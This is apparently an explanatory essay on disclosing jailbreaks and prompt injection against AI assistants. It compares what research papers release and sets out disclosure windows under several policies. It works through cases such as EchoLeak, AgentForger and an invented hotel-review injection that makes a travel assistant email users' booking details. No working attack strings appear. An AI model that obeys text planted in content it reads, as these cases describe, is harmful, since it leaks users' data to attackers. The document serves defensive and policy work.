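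That reason is weaker than it sounds. Anthropic presumably knew about the techniques, but not that they had worked on Claude Opus 4.6 in two of five conversations. Anthropic would have learned from the prompts which requests got through, and Peng and colleagues' results suggest that even one example could have helped it block similar ones.

Owiredu-Ashley also released the attacker, a language model trained to write jailbreaks because GPT-4 had refused about 85% of requests to write them. Three of the four jailbreaks came in the first round of conversation, so anyone with the hardware to run such a large model could probably produce prompts much like the withheld ones.

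Other papers from 2026 set different limits on what to disclose. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) covers prompt injection against commercial products. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) covers jailbreaks of four developers' models, and *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) covers an attack on guardrails.

| Paper | What the public gets | Who can ask for more | Warning to developers |
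|---|---|---|---|
| *ADVERSA* | Code, attacker model and scores, but no attack prompts | Researchers | None, because the techniques were known |
| *REPRO* | Code, starting prompts and one complete example | Developers of the tested models | None before submission |
| *Defusing Explosive Prompts* | Overall success rates, until every developer has had time for a fix | Vetted researchers, who can get the detector and a generator of attack templates | Under way when the paper appeared |
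| *Automated jailbreak attack* | Prompt templates and a database of attack features | Nobody needs to | Sent to four developers in January 2026 |
| *Fooling LLM Safety Guards* | The paper, test set and defence, all at once | Nobody needs to | No embargo, because a blog post had already described the attack |

A much larger release came from a contest to hijack a simulated email assistant. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025, since revised), Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues published all 208,095 distinct prompts that participants had submitted, along with the platform and details of the defences. They argued that earlier test sets were too small and repetitive, with 100 to 1,000 attacks based on fixed templates, so a defence could learn the templates and look much stronger than it was. For example, a Meta model trained to resist prompt injection had let through fewer than 5% of attacks in earlier tests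 but 32% in theirs. They also pointed out that one similar competition had released no data and another had released only its weaker attacks.

The Meta result is good evidence that defenders need real attacks to test against, but not that the attacks have to be public, since a private collection would have exposed the same weakness. Public release also lets a student or a small company check a defence without anyone's permission, even if its makers would prefer that they didn't.

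The release was also safer than most. The email assistant was imaginary, and in most rounds the attacker's goal was only to make it send a harmless confirmation. About 3,000 of the prompts got past the defences and achieved the attacker's goal. Still, the collection can help attackers. Abdelnabi and colleagues drew a list of techniques from the successful attacks and used it to generate 500 new prompts, of which 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2.

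Private access could serve most researchers who want to check a particular paper, but an offer to share "on request" lets the original researchers decide who may check their work. They may also change jobs or stop answering email. Even a researcher who gets the string may fail to reproduce the result because the developer has since updated the model. The versions, dates and settings that *REPRO* promises therefore matter almost as much as the prompts.

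### Open-science rules at conferences

Conferences can pressure researchers to publish. USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, expects them to share their artifacts, meaning the code, data and other material behind a paper. In its *Ethics and open science policy* for 2026, the conference threatened to immediately reject any paper whose researchers did not share them, even if it had conditionally accepted the paper.

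The detailed rules are less strict. For 2026, USENIX let researchers withhold material if reviewers agreed with their justification, and it gave exploits for unpatched flaws as a possible case. It recommended placing sensitive material in a permanent archive with restricted access. For 2027, USENIX names "adversarial risk" as a reason for not publishing an artifact, but still asks researchers to submit the material for confidential review.

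These rules let someone other than the paper's own researchers check a withheld string. But the reviewers check it only once, and with a restricted archive, the original researchers still decide who sees the material later.

The 2027 rules also require every paper to include an appendix on open science, and researchers who withhold material, such as an attack string, must explain why. Those who publish the string may not have to justify doing so, because the ethics appendix, compulsory in 2026, is now only strongly encouraged. However, reviewers can ask about the ethics of any paper and reject it on those grounds.

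Past practice suggests that many researchers wouldn't volunteer an explanation. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, since updated) audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 about AI agents that hack. Half the papers released code or offensive prompts. Nine described bypassing a model's guardrails, and none of those nine mentioned reporting it to the developer. Happe and Cito also compared the 2026 rules of six security conferences. All six reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds, but only four addressed coordinated disclosure, and they required or encouraged it only in certain circumstances.

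Machine learning papers often include a statement on how others can reproduce the results, and the one in *Rapid Response* says that the paper's test set, including all the attacks, is open source. The Association for Computational Linguistics' conferences, however, require researchers to notify the developer first. Researchers can meet both expectations by notifying the developer, waiting and then releasing everything, but if the developer has not fixed the flaw by then, they have to choose between the two.

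### A disclosure notice without the string

The invented notice below concerns the imaginary travel assistant from the start, here called Larkway, and follows the same five levels of detail. The right-hand column shows who can act on each part.

| Level of detail | What the notice says | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | An attacker can make the Larkway travel assistant email a user's booking details to a stranger. Larkway has confirmed the flaw and is working on a fix. | Anyone who uses the assistant |
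| Affected systems | Version 3.2 is vulnerable if it has access to email. Users should switch that access off for now. The finder has not tested other companies' assistants. | Larkway's customers |
| Class | This is a prompt injection. The hostile text is in a hotel review, and the user only has to ask for a summary of the reviews. | Businesses that run similar assistants, which can require approval before any email goes out |
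| Technique | The attack uses ordinary sentences and still works after rewording, so blocking particular phrases will not stop it. The finder will describe the method after the fix. | People who build guardrails |
| Exact string | The finder is withholding the review, which worked in 14 of 20 attempts on 2 December. Larkway and an outside coordinator have copies. Other developers, and researchers who want to check the result, can apply to the coordinator. | Larkway now, and others once the coordinator approves them |

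## How disclosure windows are set for prompt injection

The finder of the Larkway flaw has promised to describe the method after the fix, but has not said what happens if no fix arrives. A disclosure window settles this in advance by giving the developer a date when the finder will publish, even without a fix. Prompt injection has no agreed window, so finders mostly borrow one from software security, usually 45 or 90 days. Security teams chose those lengths for software that can be patched, and they suit some prompt injections much better than others.

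### Four policies and what they were designed for

CERT/CC coordinates the disclosure of flaws in all kinds of products. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets publication at 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists, to balance the public's need to know against companies' need for time to respond. CERT/CC considers this deadline already tough for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help.

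Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used products, gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it. For more than a decade, its researchers had let companies choose the disclosure date. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, so the team set a deadline to speed companies up (Google Project Zero, 2019). Between February 2015 and July 2025, companies fixed 96.9% of 1,927 flaws within the 90 days or a 14-day grace period.

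Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* also gives users time to install the patch. If a company releases one on day 47, the team publishes the details on day 77. If there is no patch by day 90 and none is due within the grace period, it publishes on day 90.

Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* is the only one of the four with rules written for AI systems. It accepts that a fix may be a filter, a guardrail or a change to the data a model can retrieve, and that retraining takes time. One passage sets a 90-day deadline, but the detailed timetable has Mindgard publishing 30 days after its first report, so a developer who receives a report should ask which applies.

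Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that the company's models find in other people's software, but not bypasses of Claude that outsiders report to the company. It is designed for a finder that can produce reports faster than people can handle them. Staff generally review each finding, include a suggested patch where they can, and try to agree on a manageable pace with an open-source project's maintainers. The disclosure window is 90 days for anything Anthropic reports before 1 January 2027, and much shorter after that.

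| Policy | Standard window | Extension | If attackers are already using the flaw | Wait between patch and full details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Case by case | Probably shorter, with no set length | None stated |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days | 14 days, if a patch is coming | 7 days, plus 3 | 30 days |
| Mindgard | 90 days or 30 days | Usually up to 30 days, renewable | May warn defenders before day 30 | None stated |
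| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | 14 days, if a fix is progressing | 7 days, plus 7 | 30 days |

### From the report to the string

A full timetable for a prompt injection has nine steps, though a finder may never reach the last.

1. **Report.** This starts the clock. Project Zero counts from the day it notifies the company, and CERT/CC typically counts from its first attempt at contact. If the clock started with the developer's reply, a developer could postpone publication by not answering. The finder reported the Larkway flaw on 2 December, so a 45-day window would end on 16 January and a 90-day window on 2 March.
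2. **Acknowledgement.** Mindgard asks for one within seven days. From January, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days of silence, and the clock will keep running while it does.
3. **Reproduction.** The developer runs the attack, several times if the first attempt fails.
4. **Grading.** Severity can decide the length of the window. When Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about it, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view, so under the new rules a maintainer could gain 15 days by calling a serious flaw moderate.
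5. **Notice to other affected developers.** CERT/CC tells trusted parties who can help with a solution, often including companies whose products aren't vulnerable. Project Zero refuses such requests by default, because it has seen early sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. Its approach works when one company can fix the flaw for everyone. A prompt injection that works on six developers' agents needs six fixes.
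6. **Fix.** Larkway might train a filter on variations of the hostile review, or stop the assistant from emailing strangers.
7. **Retest.** The finder checks the fix with reworded versions of the string as well as the original. Mindgard may keep a case open if a simple variation still gets through.
8. **Publication of the class.** The finder names the product and the kind of attack, and explains what users can do.
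9. **Release of the string.** This is optional, and the finder can put it off indefinitely.

Permiso, a security company, reported a way to make ChatGPT deliver phishing links from a web page. According to Expert Insights' *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page*, Permiso sent its report to OpenAI on 29 April 2026. OpenAI marked it "Not Reproducible", rejected a revised version as "Not Applicable", and later called it a duplicate. Permiso published on 29 May. If the report was a duplicate, somebody else had already told OpenAI about the problem, and delaying publication would have done less to keep it secret than it seemed.

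Project Zero's reasons for publishing its demonstration code don't apply to the ninth step. The team says attackers nearly always need to do substantial further work to turn its code into a usable attack, partly because it usually discloses only one link in a longer chain. It adds that attackers who wait for public disclosures prefer flaws that need little extra work. A prompt that already makes an assistant leak email needs little extra work.

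### What shortens or extends the window

Evidence that attackers are already using the flaw shortens the window most. Google calls its seven-day limit for such flaws aggressive but justifies it by saying that attackers compromise more devices and accounts each day the flaw stays secret and unpatched. Someone who finds a prompt injection flaw will seldom have such evidence, because the victim may notice nothing odd and only the developer has the logs. The developer may have to tell officials before it tells the finder, since European Union rules that took effect on 11 September 2026 require manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws within 24 hours, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

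A finder can also publish early if the developer doesn't respond, acts in bad faith or denies that the flaw exists. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* lists all three as reasons. The finders of the Grok and Notion flaws both published after their reports stalled, though trying another channel before publishing takes a few days at most.

Extensions generally depend on progress. Project Zero grants its 14-day extension only if the company commits to releasing a patch in that time. When a developer asks for more time, Mindgard considers how slow retraining is, provided that the developer protects users with filters or similar measures in the meantime. That condition is sensible for prompt injection because a developer can't get more time merely by saying that the problem is hard.

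Security teams disagree about whether to announce that a flaw exists before the disclosure window ends. In a trial that began in July 2025, Project Zero publishes the company, the product, the report date and the deadline about a week after each report. Willis (2025) called this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". CERT/CC advises "Don't tease" because, in its experience, a skilled person who knows that a feature has a flaw can find it.

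Project Zero's alerts are vague enough to avoid much of this danger, but a useful warning about prompt injection can't be so vague. Users of Larkway need to be told to switch off email access, and anyone who reads that advice learns that the attack involves email. The warning is worth that risk if users can act on it, but otherwise the finder has little reason to publish it before the fix.

### How long real cases have taken

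EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for Office programs, that let an attacker steal a company's data by sending one email, without the victim clicking on anything. The security company Aim Security reported it in January 2025. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft struggled with critical Copilot vulnerability for months*, Microsoft released a first fix in April, but new problems appeared in May, and Aim waited until they were resolved before disclosing the flaw publicly.

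| Case | Report | Fix | Publication | Time from report to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | First fix in April, full fix in May | 11 June 2025 | About five months |
| ChatGPT Agent flaws | July 2025 | Within one business day | 12 September 2025 | Six to eleven weeks |
| CERT/CC note VU#667211 | 6 March, 18 March and 8 April 2025, depending on the company | No dates given | 25 April 2025 | 50, 38 and 17 days |
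| AgentForger | 4 June 2026 | 8 June 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 49 days |

A strict 90-day deadline would have forced Aim to publish the EchoLeak flaw between 1 April and 1 May, before Microsoft had finished. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) credits the long delay in disclosure with preventing harm. Microsoft said that no customers were affected, but nobody knows whether an attacker would have found the flaw in those months, or used it if Aim had published only its general class. Meanwhile, companies that used Copilot had no warning that might have led them to restrict it.

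The ChatGPT Agent case went much faster. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two ordinary software flaws in the agent, which can operate a computer for its user. They first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, then combined them with a prompt injection and took control about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company fixed them within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product and an existing partnership with OpenAI, advantages that few finders have.

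In AgentForger, the 2026 case, one click on a ChatGPT link could create an agent inside the victim's company that followed the attacker's instructions. According to *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), Zenity, where Bargury is chief technology officer, reported the attack to OpenAI on 4 June through Bugcrowd, a platform for such reports. OpenAI acknowledged the report within a day and, within four days, removed the part of the link that carried the attacker's instructions. The attack depended on a specific mistake in the software around the model, which is the kind of flaw Bargury would report privately.

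Zenity waited another 45 days after the fix before publishing. Customers had nothing to install, so they didn't need that time to update. The wait may even have harmed some customers, because a forged agent could keep running long after the click, and a company attacked before 8 June would have wanted to know to look for one.

In both of the fast cases, OpenAI could change ordinary software. But a vendor that can do that, or that runs its service centrally, can still be slow. The security company Varonis reported another Copilot flaw to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft shipped patches on 18 August 2026, at least 230 days later, according to Varonis' *CoSnitch*.

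The CERT/CC note is about jailbreaks, but it is the best-documented example of a single disclosure window for many companies. Only the five companies that CERT/CC told first got its standard 45 days. CERT/CC described the jailbreaks as low severity on their own, which may be why it did not wait longer for Meta and X. The note names Microsoft's Copilot as affected, but its list of notified companies omits Microsoft. It also names DeepSeek as affected by the first jailbreak, but the list marks DeepSeek "Not Affected".

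### How the window should differ between systems

A short window is usually reasonable for a hosted model. Users have nothing to install, so the 30 days that Project Zero allows for patching serve little purpose. A finder could ask for a fix within 30 days and publish the class of attack as soon as a retest succeeds. If the fix requires a redesign, the developer can ask for more time and limit what the agent may do in the meantime.

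Hosted systems also change constantly. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that the company uses to find and patch weaknesses in its browser agent. A string may therefore stop working during the window even if no one has acted on the report. The finder shouldn't treat the case as closed until the developer explains what it changed. Rehberger's first Grok demonstration also stopped working, but he soon found a way around the change.

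For models with downloadable weights, the disclosure window needs two periods, one for the developer to produce a better model or guardrail and another for everyone who runs the model to install it. Willis describes a similar delay in ordinary software, which he calls the "upstream patch gap". For example, a chip maker may have a fix ready before the phone makers that use the chip have included it. Project Zero issues early alerts to help with this delay, so that companies further down the chain know to expect an update.

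When a model is downloadable, only the businesses running it can protect their users, so a finder should tell them early about the class of attack and any limits they can impose themselves. Choosing a date to publish the exact string is harder, because it could still harm people who keep running the old weights, however long the finder waits.

When many companies share a flaw, the finder or coordinator should ideally notify them all on the same day and give them one publication date. If another affected company is found later, restarting the window for everyone would give that company its full time but leave the other companies' users uninformed for longer. Had CERT/CC restarted its 45-day window when it told X, it would have published on 23 May instead of 25 April. A fixed limit on the total delay would stop repeated discoveries from postponing publication indefinitely.

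Shared flaws can justify very long windows. Google extended Project Zero's deadline to 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in computer processors. That was one of a handful of exceptions, covering 10 of 2,103 reports. Anthropic sets no fixed window for flaws that affect many projects, but aims to give every maintainer the information and support to respond before publication.

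For a flaw with no complete fix, the disclosure window should end on a fixed date or when the developer has limited the damage (for example, by making the assistant ask before it sends email), whichever comes first. In March 2026, Zenity published attacks that exploit one such flaw in AI browsers, including Perplexity's Comet. Bargury called the flaw "an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems".

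When a developer says it won't fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the technical details along with its own assessment of the developer's answer. It reasons that a developer who denies having a security problem can't object to people discussing it, and says that developers have assessed its reports more carefully as a result. Following this rule in full for prompt injection would mean publishing a working attack string against a system that nobody intends to change. A finder could instead publish only the class of attack and the developer's refusal to fix the flaw.

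### The dispute over 90 days

On 16 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would cut its disclosure window to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) argues that the old policy assumed that fixes moved at human speed and that two people were unlikely to find the same flaw. AI models can now help write the fixes, and when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery but gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether 30 days is the right number.

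Maintainers had been arguing about this since the spring. In April, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using language models to search open-source software for security flaws. Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large projects, was tempted to assume that others could easily find the same flaws and to stop handling these reports in secret.

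The projects already limited secrecy to 90 days. In a message the next day, Stanley explained that the number of private reports was causing accidental early breaches of embargoes. Developers were also pasting secret reports into public AI services to get help with fixes. Making reports public on arrival would let many more people help.

Colleagues gave Stanley several reasons to keep the existing system. Some AI companies promise not to train their models on what business customers type. When companies do train on this input, new information takes about six months to appear in the model, which is longer than the embargo. Searching with a model also takes time and money, so a flaw that one person found this way isn't necessarily trivial for others to find. Stanley decided to keep embargoes for now but avoid unnecessary ones.

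The first two replies concern leaks through training data and don't address Anthropic's main point, which is that two people can run the same model on the same code and find the same flaw without either leaking anything. The cost of searching is a better objection, but it weakens as models become cheaper and more capable.

Project Zero has not followed Anthropic. In late October 2026 it was still giving companies deadlines 90 days away. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 57 of that year's reports as resolved by 3 November, and the fix times give some idea of what a shorter window would do:

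| Time taken to fix | Reports | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 19 | 33% |
| Within 45 days | 29 | 51% |
| Within 90 days | 54 | 95% |

Two-thirds of these fixes would have missed a 30-day deadline. The list leaves out reports that were still open. Six of those were already overdue, including five for Google's own Android and Pixel products, and counting them would raise the share. But these fixes were made under a 90-day deadline, and companies might well work faster under a stricter one. Companies that know they have 90 days may use them, and Project Zero's history suggests that deadlines do make companies faster.

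Volunteer maintainers may be less able to speed up. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Some of the reports were recent, and maintainers may have fixed other flaws without telling Anthropic, but Anthropic has clearly reported flaws faster than maintainers have fixed them. Anthropic had also held some serious reports past its own 90-day deadline, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days before publication. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws had already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one.

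More help with fixes would make a disclosure window of either length easier to meet. In June, about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites, a shared response team with a single disclosure process for critical open-source projects. Anthropic also offers some maintainers free access to scanning and to its models.

For prompt injection, Anthropic's argument is strongest when a developer can fix the flaw quickly, as OpenAI did with AgentForger, because 90 days of silence would then protect hardly anyone. The argument is weaker when the product needs a redesign. In the closest equivalent in ordinary software, where a flaw requires a change to a technical standard or is in a system that is hard to update, Anthropic itself will agree on a separate timetable with the company responsible.
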